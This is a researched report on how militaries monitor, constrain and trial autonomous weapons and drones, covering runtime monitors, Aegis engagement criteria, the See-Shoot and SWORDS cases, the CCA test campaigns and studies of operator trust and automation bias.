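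In the truck, the monitor would be a separate program that repeatedly measures the truck's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. Engineers would set the boundary using the stopping-distance formula. At 10 m/s the truck needs 17.5 metres to stop, so the boundary at that speed would be 17.5 metres plus a margin for error. While the truck is farther than that from any obstacle, the main software drives without intervention. When the truck reaches the boundary, a switch transfers control from the main software to a simple recovery function that brakes in a straight line. Once the truck has stopped, a person can investigate or let the main software resume.

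Engineers need to trust only the monitor, the switch and the brakes, which are much simpler than the main software, so they do not need to understand everything that software might do. The same wrapper can also supervise different programs, as long as each connects to it properly. This could help with the frequent software updates that CCA suppliers hope to make, since an update need not invalidate the evidence about the wrapper. Testers can try more ambitious behaviour with less risk of losing the vehicle.

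According to the guidebook, the wrapper makes the whole system more complex, uses computing power, and needs its own testing. The hardest part is deciding where the boundary lies and checking it quickly enough.

This soon becomes difficult in the truck example. The 17.5-metre figure holds only if the obstacle is stationary. A vehicle approaching at 5 m/s covers 15 metres in the three seconds the truck takes to stop, so the boundary has to move out to 32.5 metres. Slopes, mud and heavy loads change it again. A boundary that allows for the worst combination of these would stop the truck constantly, and its crew might well look for a way to switch the monitor off.

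A monitor can also miss the same things as the system it supervises. If it relies on the same camera that failed to detect a pedestrian, it will calculate that the road is clear. The guidebook allows for machine learning in its anomaly detector, but a learned monitor may be as hard to check as the software it is supposed to restrain.

Choosing a recovery action is difficult for some machines. A truck can usually stop, but stopping in a convoy under fire may be the worst thing it could do. An aeroplane cannot stop, so it might climb or circle instead, both of which need clear airspace. For a weapon, the obvious recovery is to hold fire, which protects an airliner misidentified as a missile but leaves a ship exposed if the object really is a missile. If a simple trusted function could tell the two apart, the designers would already have used it.

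### Preset criteria on Aegis warships

Commanders of US Navy cruisers and destroyers have dealt with that last problem for decades by deciding in advance what the Aegis combat system may do. Aegis connects the ship's radars, computers and missiles. It has an automatic mode for attacks that would overwhelm the crew, and, according to CNAS, it can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

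Before the ship enters a dangerous area, its crew load sets of engagement criteria, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each statement describes a kind of radar track by features such as speed, height, distance, direction and reply to an identification signal. It also sets the response to a matching track, such as alerting the crew or, in automatic mode, firing unless someone intervenes. The real values are secret, but in an invented example, a commander might allow automatic fire only against objects that fly below 50 metres, approach the ship faster than 250 m/s and give no friendly reply. Many anti-ship missiles would meet those conditions, but few airliners would.

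The commander can narrow the criteria near a busy air route, perhaps by requiring approval for every shot, and widen them if intelligence indicates a mass attack. Unlike the staged widening of a new system's limits, these adjustments are usually made because the threat has changed, and the commander may reverse them the same day. They also address the British inquiry's complaint that Patriot's criteria were too broad for the war in Iraq.

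Preset criteria limit the harm from slowness and confusion during an attack, because the crew can make the difficult choices beforehand, but they do not protect against a wrong prediction. A damaged friendly jet flying in low and fast with a dead transponder could meet every condition in the invented example.

Returning control to people can also be dangerous. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes the disaster to commanders being overloaded by several apparent threats near a commercial air route, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it.

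### Guns on the Gaza border

In other cases, an armed force has kept human approval as the first limit on a new kind of weapon. *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (Opall-Rome, 2007), published in Defense News, reported that in June 2007 Israel was in the last stages of operational testing of See-Shoot along its 60-kilometre border with Gaza. The state-owned company Rafael had developed the system, in which ground sensors, drones and crewed aircraft supplied information to gun stations along the fence. According to an extract in The Dish's *Robot Guns* (2007), someone verified a target and authorised its destruction, and an operator in a command centre then pushed a button to fire.

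This made the guns remotely operated rather than autonomous, although the press wrote of "automated kill zones". Israeli officers reportedly said that they would keep a human in the loop at first, which implied that they might later remove the operator. The blog righthandclips (2007) quotes another Defense News passage, in which someone involved in the project says that the ultimate aim is a "closed-loop sensor-to-shooter system" on a single network. That could equally mean a system that fires by itself or one in which sensors and guns share data but a person still decides whether to fire.

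The army seems to have kept a human operator in the system. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes a working version in which observers activated the guns from a command centre. Middle East Eye later reported that the army had used the system only in Gaza since 2008 and was preparing to install it at checkpoints in the occupied West Bank, still under remote control. If that is right, the army planned to use the system in more places without changing the approval rule.

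Human approval could prevent the guns from firing at an animal or because of a faulty sensor, but it could not correct a permissive rule about whom to shoot. Each gun could cover a no-go zone nearly 1,500 metres deep, according to the passage in righthandclips. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* quotes a senior official as saying that nobody had "any business approaching our border fence". An operator who accepted that view might treat a person's presence in the zone as most of the evidence needed to fire, and requiring the operator's approval would then do little to protect a farmer looking for a lost goat.

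### SWORDS in Iraq

SWORDS was a small tracked robot armed with a machine gun, and a soldier drove and fired it by radio. The US Army had planned to send 18 to Iraq in the spring of 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq*, but it sent three in the summer of 2007. The following April, a story spread that the robots had turned their guns on their own side and the Army had rushed them home. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) was a joking version, but many people repeated the story seriously.

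The people responsible for the robots gave a different account. Kevin Fahey, the Army executive whose conference remarks had started the story, told Wired's defence blog, Danger Room, that SWORDS was "still deployed" (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, 2008). The Army's robotics project office said the 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat. Shay quotes that statement in full but still writes that the Army stopped the trial before the robots fired a shot.

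The part about unexpected movement was partly true. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reports Fahey's explanation that a turret had moved without a command, that no gun had fired by itself, and that "everybody lost confidence in it". The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, told Danger Room of three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, testers left a robot on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours, and it slid downhill after its motor began to overheat and shut off. Magnuson's later *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* says that a robot's chassis had moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment. These accounts disagree about what moved and when, and Foster-Miller had an interest in playing the problem down. None of them supports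 the claim that a robot deliberately aimed at soldiers, which SWORDS had no software to do.

The slide shows how a recovery action can cause a new hazard. Shutting off a hot motor is sensible on level ground but not on a steep hill. The slide also happened well outside the conditions of the official tests. *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006), a presentation by Foster-Miller's programme manager and the Army's project officer, reports success on slopes of up to 40 per cent, or about 22 degrees.

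The same presentation lists the limits the Army requested before deployment. Engineers disabled firing on the move because the gun mount was not stabilised. They made the operator follow a set sequence to arm and fire. They also added a warning for when the radio link deteriorated, and a kill switch that worked beyond the range at which a soldier could usefully control the robot. The first version could operate 400 to 800 metres from its operator with a clear line of sight, but only 100 to 200 metres without one.

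According to a report quoted by the blogger jjwiseman (2007), a weak radio signal could once delay a command to the robot by up to eight seconds. At its top speed of seven feet per second, the robot could have travelled 56 feet in that time. Engineers changed the robot to ignore any command that did not arrive promptly, so that an old order to fire could not take effect after the scene had changed.

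These measures dealt fairly well with mistaken or delayed firing. They did not reassure commanders about a robot that might move by itself, since requiring a soldier to approve each shot did not prevent faults such as a loose wire. Army commanders in Iraq therefore added a much cruder limit, keeping the robots in fixed positions, weighed down with sandbags. Magnuson reported that Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, asked why they did not "just put it on a tripod".

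Quinn was partly trying to sell robots, but his complaint was fair. The sandbags completely contained the movement problem, but they also made it impossible to learn whether engineers had fixed it. Quinn added that the Army had no tactics and procedures for armed ground robots and could not develop them until it had enough robots for soldiers to train with. The Army had approved 80 more but never built them.

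## How trial campaigns produce an operating concept

The US Army sent SWORDS to Iraq without *tactics and procedures*, the detailed methods that crews follow. It also had no settled *operating concept*, which describes what a system is for, who commands it and how a force fights with it.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’* describes one possible operating concept for the CCA. A fighter pilot manages a handful of drones that carry electronic-warfare equipment. The drones disrupt enemy air defences so that crewed jets can get through behind them. Somebody still has to find out how many drones a pilot can manage during a fight, who takes charge of them if the enemy shoots the pilot down, and what they should do when the enemy jams their radios. The answers will affect which operating limits the Air Force can relax and which it must keep.

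Armed forces try to answer such questions with a *trial campaign*, a planned series of simulations, exercises and deployments in which each event settles questions for the next. The US Air Force is running one for the CCA but has published very few of its findings.

### Discovery, hypothesis testing and demonstration

A standard American account of the method comes from two books by David Alberts and Richard Hayes, written for a Pentagon research programme on command and control. *Code of best practice for experimentation* divides experiments by purpose. In a discovery experiment, organisers give people something new and watch what they do with it. A hypothesis-testing experiment tests a specific prediction of the form "if we do this, that will follow" in a way that could disprove it. A demonstration shows an audience something the organisers already know will work. The later book, *Campaigns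 of Experimentation* (2005), is about linking experiments so that knowledge of one idea matures over time.

Suppose a navy wants a drone boat to scout ahead of a convoy. It first gives eight crews a simulator and very few instructions. Most crews send the boat far ahead, and several lose it when the simulated enemy jams the radio, because they do not know where it will go. Nobody had thought to ask about that, and the purpose of a discovery experiment is to find such questions.

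The navy then predicts that crews will recover the boat sooner if it returns to the last place it had a signal than if it carries on with its mission. Each crew tries both versions, and half start with each, so that practice does not favour one. If the prediction holds in the simulator and then at sea, the navy can demonstrate the boat to the captains who will use it.

Trial results could lead to a procedure, a software change or a revised limit. Crews might agree on a meeting point before sending the boat ahead, and engineers might program the boat to go there whenever it loses the signal. If the boat returned safely in open water but cut across other ships' paths near a port, the navy might let it scout beyond radio range only in open water. After engineers changed how the boat crosses traffic, the navy would repeat the port trial and could widen the limit if the boat kept clear of other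 ships.

Each of these responses has a drawback. A new procedure is quick and inexpensive, but it gives tired people one more thing to remember. A software change helps every crew, but it may invalidate earlier test results. A tighter limit gives engineers time, but it rules out work the boat could have done near the port. Organisers will often be tempted to write a procedure because it lets the campaign keep to its schedule.

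### Why a series teaches more than one large exercise

Kass, an analyst with the US Army's Operational Test Command, wrote a guide to military experiments for professional testers. In his framework, a sound experiment must meet four requirements. The participants must be able to use the new system, the analysts must be able to detect a difference, they must be able to tell what caused it, and the result must apply to real operations.

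One event can hardly do all of this. A simulator lets analysts change one thing at a time, so they can be fairly sure what caused a result, but it doesn't reproduce cold, fear or shortages of spare parts. A live exercise is more realistic, but so many things change at once that analysts may not know why one side won.

A live exercise also covers few cases. The drone boat might operate by day or night, with or without jamming, and alone or in a group of four, which already makes eight combinations. A simulator could run all eight many times in a week, while a large exercise might cover one or two of them once.

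Kass therefore recommends campaigns, including an approach called model-exercise-model. Analysts simulate many cases, pick a few worth trying live, correct the model with the results, and run it again. In *Discovery Experimentation Campaign*, a tutorial from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Numrich and Woods propose using training simulators with real people at the controls to revise tactics for either side's new technology.

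Millennium Challenge, which the US military held in the summer of 2002, is the best-known warning about large exercises. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, and he launched a surprise attack with missiles and small boats that sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and later restricted what he could do. He stepped aside in protest, complaining that they had scripted the result.

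The organisers said in their defence that thousands of people were waiting to carry out other parts of the exercise, which needed a fleet. This was a fair point, but such a tight schedule also makes one huge event a poor place to test a doubtful idea. In a series of smaller trials, the organisers could have stopped, changed the fleet's tactics and repeated the attack a month later.

Large exercises are still useful for finding problems that appear only at scale. Dozens of aircraft competing for radio frequencies may cause trouble that four would not, and a headquarters that can handle reports from one drone may be unable to handle reports from twenty. It makes sense to hold them late, after smaller trials have dealt with the simpler faults.

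A campaign can also carry errors from early trials into later ones. If the simulated drone always responds to commands instantly, crews will build tactics around that, and everyone may treat those tactics as settled by the time a real drone responds late. Someone has to go back and check the early results, but this work is tedious and easy to skip.

### From a detachment to a squadron

A National Academies committee reviewed the US Air Force's record on experimentation in *The Role of Experimentation Campaigns in the Air Force Innovation Life Cycle* (2016). Ward, a committee member, reported in *NAS Experimentation Report Briefing* (2018) that the committee had found pockets of good practice but "too little space, time, and funding" for experiments across the service.

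The Experimental Operations Unit is the CCA's dedicated team for this work. It began in 2023 as a detachment of the 53rd Wing, about two years before the first CCA flew, and became a squadron at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, on 5 June 2025. Slayton (2025) reported in *Air Force sets up new Experimental Operations Unit for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* that the unit would start with simulations at two centres on the base and later carry out flights based on them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the flights would check the simulated results and refine the tactics. This is broadly Kass's model-exercise-model approach.

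Early work had already influenced the design. In January 2025 Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said planners had expected to need complex AI but had ended up with "simple autonomy, simple algorithms" and a little AI. He also said they had reduced pilots' workload enough for pilots to use the drones effectively. No CCA had flown by then, so his evidence about workload must have come from simulations or other aircraft. The finding is useful, but it could easily fail to hold in combat.

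The Air Force also used other aircraft as stand-ins. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes a series of tests that began in February 2025 with a check of the connection between Shield AI's Hivemind software and an uncrewed jet. The connection followed a government standard that is supposed to let any approved program run on any approved aircraft. A later trial ended in a simulated air-to-air kill. In November, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to take control of an MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone, and an F-22 pilot did so again in February 2026.

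Hivemind flew on a CCA only after that. Its maker, Shield AI, announced in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) that it had completed every test point needed to show that the software and aircraft worked together. The YFQ-44A also ran both Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice software during a single flight. These small steps were sensible and gave some evidence that the standard connection works, but little evidence about whether either program makes good decisions.

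### Edwards and Creech

The squadron's exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California, which the Air Force announced in April 2026, focused mostly on getting the YFQ-44A into the air and keeping it there, and the munition involved was inert. In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, Lt. Col. Jensen, the unit's commander, says that an operator rather than an engineer or test pilot controlled the prototype on every sortie.

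The operators had a good deal of help. Edwards Air Force Base credits its 411th Flight Test Squadron, which handles developmental testing of the CCA, with leading the effort to house the aircraft, prepare the airfield and keep radio frequencies clear. A base photograph shows Anduril technicians maintaining a YFQ-44A with the airmen. The exercise therefore did not show that an ordinary squadron could run the aircraft by itself.

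The Air Force says the sorties refined its procedures for deploying and sustaining the drones. It did not say how many sorties it flew or cancelled, or describe any procedure it changed. Jensen said the unit was learning at a "risk tolerance accepted by the USAF’s most senior leaders". Senior leaders had apparently agreed to let operators fly prototypes this early, but the Air Force did not publish the conditions.

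In July the squadron took YFQ-44A drones to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for several days to practise Agile Combat Employment, the Air Force's term for spreading aircraft among small bases so that an enemy cannot easily destroy them together. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that airmen serviced and refuelled the drones, loaded them with inert AIM-120 air-to-air missiles and launched them again. The drones flew near crewed aircraft, but the combat scenarios were simulated. Dutch personnel attended because the Netherlands and the United States are working on compatible systems.

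During the exercise, airmen assessed what they would need to operate CCAs from remote airstrips. Their findings could decide much of the operating concept, because a plan to scatter them among such airstrips will not work if each drone needs a large ground crew and several lorries of equipment. The Air Force did not publish the airmen's figures, but its operational testers watched and collected data, so people outside the unit will at least have a record to examine.

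Between these exercises, the squadron had a chance to learn from Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which the company first developed for Australia's air force. The drone flew with American and allied aircraft in the Pacific exercise Valiant Shield from 22 June to 1 July. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* reports Boeing's claim that the exercise gave the Experimental Operations Unit information about deploying and maintaining such drones. That information may well be useful for planning bases and supplies, but it is little help in predicting how the software on a YFQ-44A will behave.

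### Weapons, airborne control and formation flight

The July missile shot is the clearest example of a live trial informing a model. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, Gen. White says that moving from carrying an inert weapon to releasing one let engineers check their digital models against actual data. The missile was inert and the target virtual, so the shot tested the release and the sequence of commands leading to it, but not whether the drone and its pilot could find and hit a real enemy.

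The YFQ-42A launches its missile from an internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*), unlike the YFQ-44A, so it needed its own test in December. A missile leaving a bay has to pass cleanly through disturbed air close to the fuselage, and the YFQ-44A's successful shot could not show whether the YFQ-42A's missile would do so.

In October an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to one YFQ-44A, whose software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov lists six organisations that took part, including a test wing, a software engineering group and the Experimental Operations Unit. The Air Force said it would use the data for software integration, further testing and developing its ideas about how to use CCAs. But as Singsit noted, it did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or the software.

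Shield AI, the software supplier, filled in one of these gaps in November. According to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*, the company said that Hivemind had carried out the F-22 pilot's orders and had also flown several CCAs in formation, which it called two firsts in three weeks. UA.News noted that the company did not say how many drones had flown in formation on 26 October or which models they were.

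The two flights make a reasonable sequence, since one tested a pilot's control of a single drone and the other tested coordination among several. The operating concept depends on combining these abilities so that one busy pilot can direct a group. Neither announcement describes a flight in which a pilot did this.

### Emerald Flag

The 96th Test Wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has led Emerald Flag, an exercise that emphasizes communications and command, since 2020. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reported in September that the Air Force planned to send CCAs to the exercise. Trevithick and Altman later tracked two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. As of 3 December, the Air Force had confirmed that its drones had set out for the exercise but had released no results.

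Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, had explained the aims at a conference in September. The drones would join a mock offensive with older and newer crewed fighters, and the unit would run the whole chain of CCA tasks live for the first time. He expected the drones' part to be small. Some of his questions were basic, such as whether the radio works and whether the "target" button does what it should. He also hoped pilots would begin to trust the drones.

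Getting the two drones from Creech to Tyndall was itself a trial, because the bases are about 1,785 miles apart and neither drone can refuel in flight. American aviation authorities restrict where uncrewed aircraft may fly, including military ones, so the Air Force must have obtained special clearances. Trevithick and Altman think crewed aircraft surely escorted the drones.

### Has the Air Force widened any limit?

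No public document shows that the Air Force has permanently widened an operating limit on a CCA. The trials have become more ambitious, with the drones going from carrying inert missiles to releasing them, from flying singly to flying in groups, and from a desert range to a flight across the country to Florida. But a test team can get one-time permission to do something that no one else is allowed to do. The clearance for the Florida flight may resemble the one-time release that first allowed F-35s to fly to Eglin.

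Officially, the rule about weapons has not changed. The Air Force's July announcement says that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a person always decides on release. But in the same announcement, White says that the drone can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot chooses a particular target and the drone handles the remaining steps. They would be much harder to reconcile if the pilot could set the parameters as an area of sky and a type of aircraft, because the drone would then be selecting its own targets. The announcement does not say how broad the parameters may be.

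The CCA trials are also difficult to match to Alberts and Hayes's categories. The trials at Edwards and Creech look like discovery experiments, since operators tried the aircraft and noted what happened. The Air Force called the F-22 flight a demonstration. Hypothesis tests are harder to find, because the Air Force has not published a prediction that one of these events could have disproved. Its staff may have written many such predictions privately. Without seeing them, outsiders cannot tell how difficult a test each successful flight was.

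### Drone boats in the Gulf and off California

The US Navy took a less orderly approach with small drone boats. In September 2021 it set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain to bring uncrewed systems and AI into the fleet that patrols the waters around the Arabian Peninsula. The task force relied heavily on commercial craft such as the Saildrone Explorer, a small wind-powered boat that carries cameras and other sensors. It soon used them for real surveillance, alternating patrols with exercises. One exercise in early 2022 brought together more than 80 uncrewed systems from ten countries.

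The Saildrones were slow and unarmed, so mistakes were unlikely to hurt anyone. Real patrols also exposed them to events that planners might not have thought to include in a trial. In late August and early September 2022, Iranian ships twice seized Saildrones and returned them after American warships arrived. An operating concept for unattended boats therefore has to cover what happens when someone seizes one.

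The task force added weapons later. In October 2023 a drone boat fired small guided munitions at a target boat, and the Navy said a person had decided to engage. A few months later the task force created a separate group to focus on operational deployments. The task force followed roughly the same order as the Air Force, from unarmed patrols to a supervised live shot, but it did much more of its learning where it expected to operate.

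During separate Navy tests off California in 2025, an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, Reuters reported that August. The captain was thrown into the water but survived. Weeks later, another boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second drone boat struck its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the sea. Nobody appears to have been seriously hurt in either accident.

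A person familiar with the incidents told Reuters that they resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris, which provided some of that software. The CCA also combines one company's aircraft with another company's software, so the Air Force had good reason to test that connection separately before attempting anything difficult.

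The accidents suggest requiring crews to disable a boat's engine before towing it, and changing the software so that every boat stops when one stops reporting its position. Until engineers had tested the software change, a limit could keep moving boats several hundred metres from a stalled one. The Navy does not appear to have published which changes it made, if any. Still, the public knows more about what went wrong in these tests than about any difficulty at Edwards or Creech, largely because someone gave Reuters the videos.

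### Chinese trial units

Little reliable information is available about how China tests autonomous systems with its military units, but the Chinese air force has units that develop tactics for new aircraft before ordinary brigades receive them. Outside analysts, who rely heavily on photographs and satellite images, have identified the 176th Brigade at Dingxin, in the Gobi Desert, as one of these units. They believe it was among the first to receive the J-20 stealth fighter, in about 2016.

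China may use the same system for drones, but that is only a guess. In November 2025 its air force released a video of a GJ-11 combat drone flying with a J-20 and an electronic-warfare jet. The video showed that the three could fly near each other, but not who was controlling the drone, how much it decided for itself, or what limits applied to it. American announcements about the CCA also leave out a lot, but they do name the units involved and identify which weapons were inert.

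### Can trials be trusted?

People who run a military trial often need it to succeed. The Air Force had already ordered CCAs and autonomy software before the Creech exercise, in awards described in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The exercise came too late to affect the decision to start production, but it could still influence how the Air Force used the drones or how many more it bought. MeriTalk reported that the House of Representatives had voted to cut nearly $137 million from CCA research, while the White House wanted nearly $1 billion to start buying the aircraft. An embarrassing failure that month would have put funding at risk, though this does not mean that anyone staged the exercise.

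Holding the trial during a training exercise can make this pressure worse. The exercise is mainly meant to train troops, so organisers will seldom delay it for a drone that fails to start, and the drone's team may not get another turn. A team in that position will naturally choose a task it knows the drone can do, which makes the trial a demonstration even if everyone calls it an experiment.

Friendly conditions are a more serious problem for the CCA. Most known flights took place over the deserts of Nevada and California, which have clear skies and large military ranges. At Edwards, the test wing kept other users from interfering with the drones' radio frequencies, which an enemy would try to jam. The Air Force may have tested the drones against jamming without saying so, but the public accounts of Edwards, Creech and the October flights give no evidence of it.

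The crews are also not typical. The Experimental Operations Unit exists to work with CCAs, so its members will have more practice with them than any ordinary fighter squadron will at first. They can also ask the manufacturer's technicians for help. Such operators may hide a drone's faults by correcting them without reporting them. The unit can prevent some of this by recording every correction an operator makes, however minor it seems.

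Organisers can also make trials harder by writing down beforehand what would count as failure, giving the opposing side real freedom and a reason to win, and accepting the result when that side wins. Before relying on a procedure from Edwards or Creech, the Air Force could hand the drones to a regular squadron for a week, keep Anduril staff away from the aircraft, and jam the radios.

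## How operators learn when to rely on the system

If the Air Force hands its drones to a regular squadron, the pilots will inherit the Experimental Operations Unit's tactics and procedures, but they will still have to learn when to leave the software alone and when to step in. No manual can cover every case, because software sometimes fails in situations its makers did not foresee. Pilots will rely largely on experience, and a few good or bad flights can easily mislead them.

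### Relying too much and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two ways operators misjudge when to rely on automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, for example by no longer monitoring it. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved misuse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes disaster as an example of disuse. According to the paper, the Aegis system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

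False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a good alarm can produce many of them. Suppose a drone boat's collision alarm detects 99% of dangerous encounters and also goes off in 1% of safe ones. If one encounter in a thousand is dangerous, the crew will hear roughly ten false alarms for every real one. Many crews would start to ignore it. Engineers can make the alarm less sensitive, but then it will miss more dangerous encounters. Parasuraman and Riley observed that designers often set this trade-off without considering how rare the danger is.

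They also criticised designers and managers who automate whatever they can and leave people to do the rest. A navy that tells a sailor to watch a silent screen for eight hours makes misuse likely, however conscientious the sailor is.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, add that trust should have good *resolution*, rising and falling noticeably as the system's ability changes. It should also be *specific*, so that an operator can trust a boat's steering without trusting its judgement of other vessels.

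Operators' trust can be accurate on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose a patrol boat's software correctly identifies 95% of vessels in clear weather but only 55% in fog. If the boat meets 100 vessels in each condition, the software is right 75% of the time overall. The crew believes it is right 75% of the time in any weather. That belief is accurate on average, but the crew trusts the software too little in clear weather and too much in fog.

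The crew has time to check 100 of the boat's 200 identifications, and a check catches any mistake. The software makes 5 mistakes in clear weather and 45 in fog. Because the crew trusts the boat equally in both conditions, it checks half of the identifications in each and catches about 25 of the 50 mistakes. If it had used all 100 checks on the foggy encounters, it would have caught 45 mistakes and missed 5 instead of about 25.

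Asking the crew how much they trust the boat would not reveal this problem. Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. An operator who has no time to do the job himself may rely on software he distrusts, while another may trust the software but find it too much trouble to switch on. Trainers therefore need to watch what operators check and when they intervene.

### F-16 pilots and the ground collision system

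The best-studied military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because its pilot has passed out or become disoriented, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then gives control back. Its designers expected it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before. But pilots can switch it off, so its value depends on whether they trust it enough to leave it on.

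Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots answered an online survey about their attitudes and experience. The researchers then interviewed them for 20 minutes to an hour and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

Avoiding nuisance activations built the pilots' trust more than anything else did. A fighter pilot may fly close to the ground on purpose, and an unnecessary pull-up could ruin an attack. Earlier collision warnings had often gone off too soon, partly because engineers had set them by height. The Auto-GCAS team set its system's activation by time instead. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety so engineers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier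 or later than intended.

These flights gave the engineers what they called a *nuisance budget*. Suppose an aircraft in a certain dive must start its pull-up within 6 seconds to miss the ground, and pilots start theirs after 4.5 seconds. An automatic pull-up before 4.5 seconds would annoy them, so the budget is the remaining 1.5 seconds. The pilots also wanted the manoeuvre to be aggressive, because a gentle one would have to begin sooner.

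Three other things helped. The pilots had seen the system work reliably in tests. Its 5-g, wings-level pull-up was close to what they would have done themselves. And two chevrons on the pilot's display moved toward each other as the danger grew, so the pull-up did not surprise the pilot.

Lyons and colleagues worried that the chevrons might also encourage misuse, because a pilot in combat could use them to judge how low he could safely fly. Pilots who think the system will always save them may take risks that its designers never expected.

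In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study, because fifteen test pilots with long experience of a system cannot show how ordinary squadrons will react to it. They also surveyed 142 operational pilots online. The pilots' trust was related to their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation. Pilots who thought the system useful tended to use it more, and ease of use seemed to matter less. A single survey can't show which came first, since using the system may also persuade a pilot that it is useful.

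Operational pilots could also draw on reports of real rescues. The system saved an F-16 from crashing in Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country meeting the test squadron after the system recovered his aircraft while he was unconscious. By then the system had reportedly saved four pilots, though the squadron was still testing fixes for problems that had appeared in service.

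These findings apply only partly to an autonomous drone. Auto-GCAS does one thing for a few seconds, and the pilot can usually tell whether it was necessary. A drone's software makes many kinds of decision, often far from the pilot directing it. If it wrongly classifies a distant aircraft as harmless, the pilot may never find out, and so may never learn from the error.

### Following a machine's advice

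Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people let a machine change their minds. They sampled about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Sweden, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers.

Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to judge whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

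Participants changed their answers about 23% of the time when they had the chance, and more often when they thought the adviser was well tested. A well-tested human was the most persuasive adviser, but when advisers were still in testing, participants preferred the algorithm to the human.

With other factors held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers to follow the algorithm about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that beginners gain confidence in AI faster than they learn its limits. If so, a one-hour introduction to AI could make some operators more likely to trust it when they shouldn't.

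The study's main measure counts every change of answer, including sensible changes from wrong to right. A higher rate therefore does not necessarily indicate *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

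Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public were suitable participants because fairly junior personnel do such work and there was no reason to expect those personnel to behave differently. Their later study with Samotin suggests that future officers do behave differently, which is a good reason to be careful about applying the earlier results to trained crews.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to identify the aircraft themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. The cadets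 also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction.

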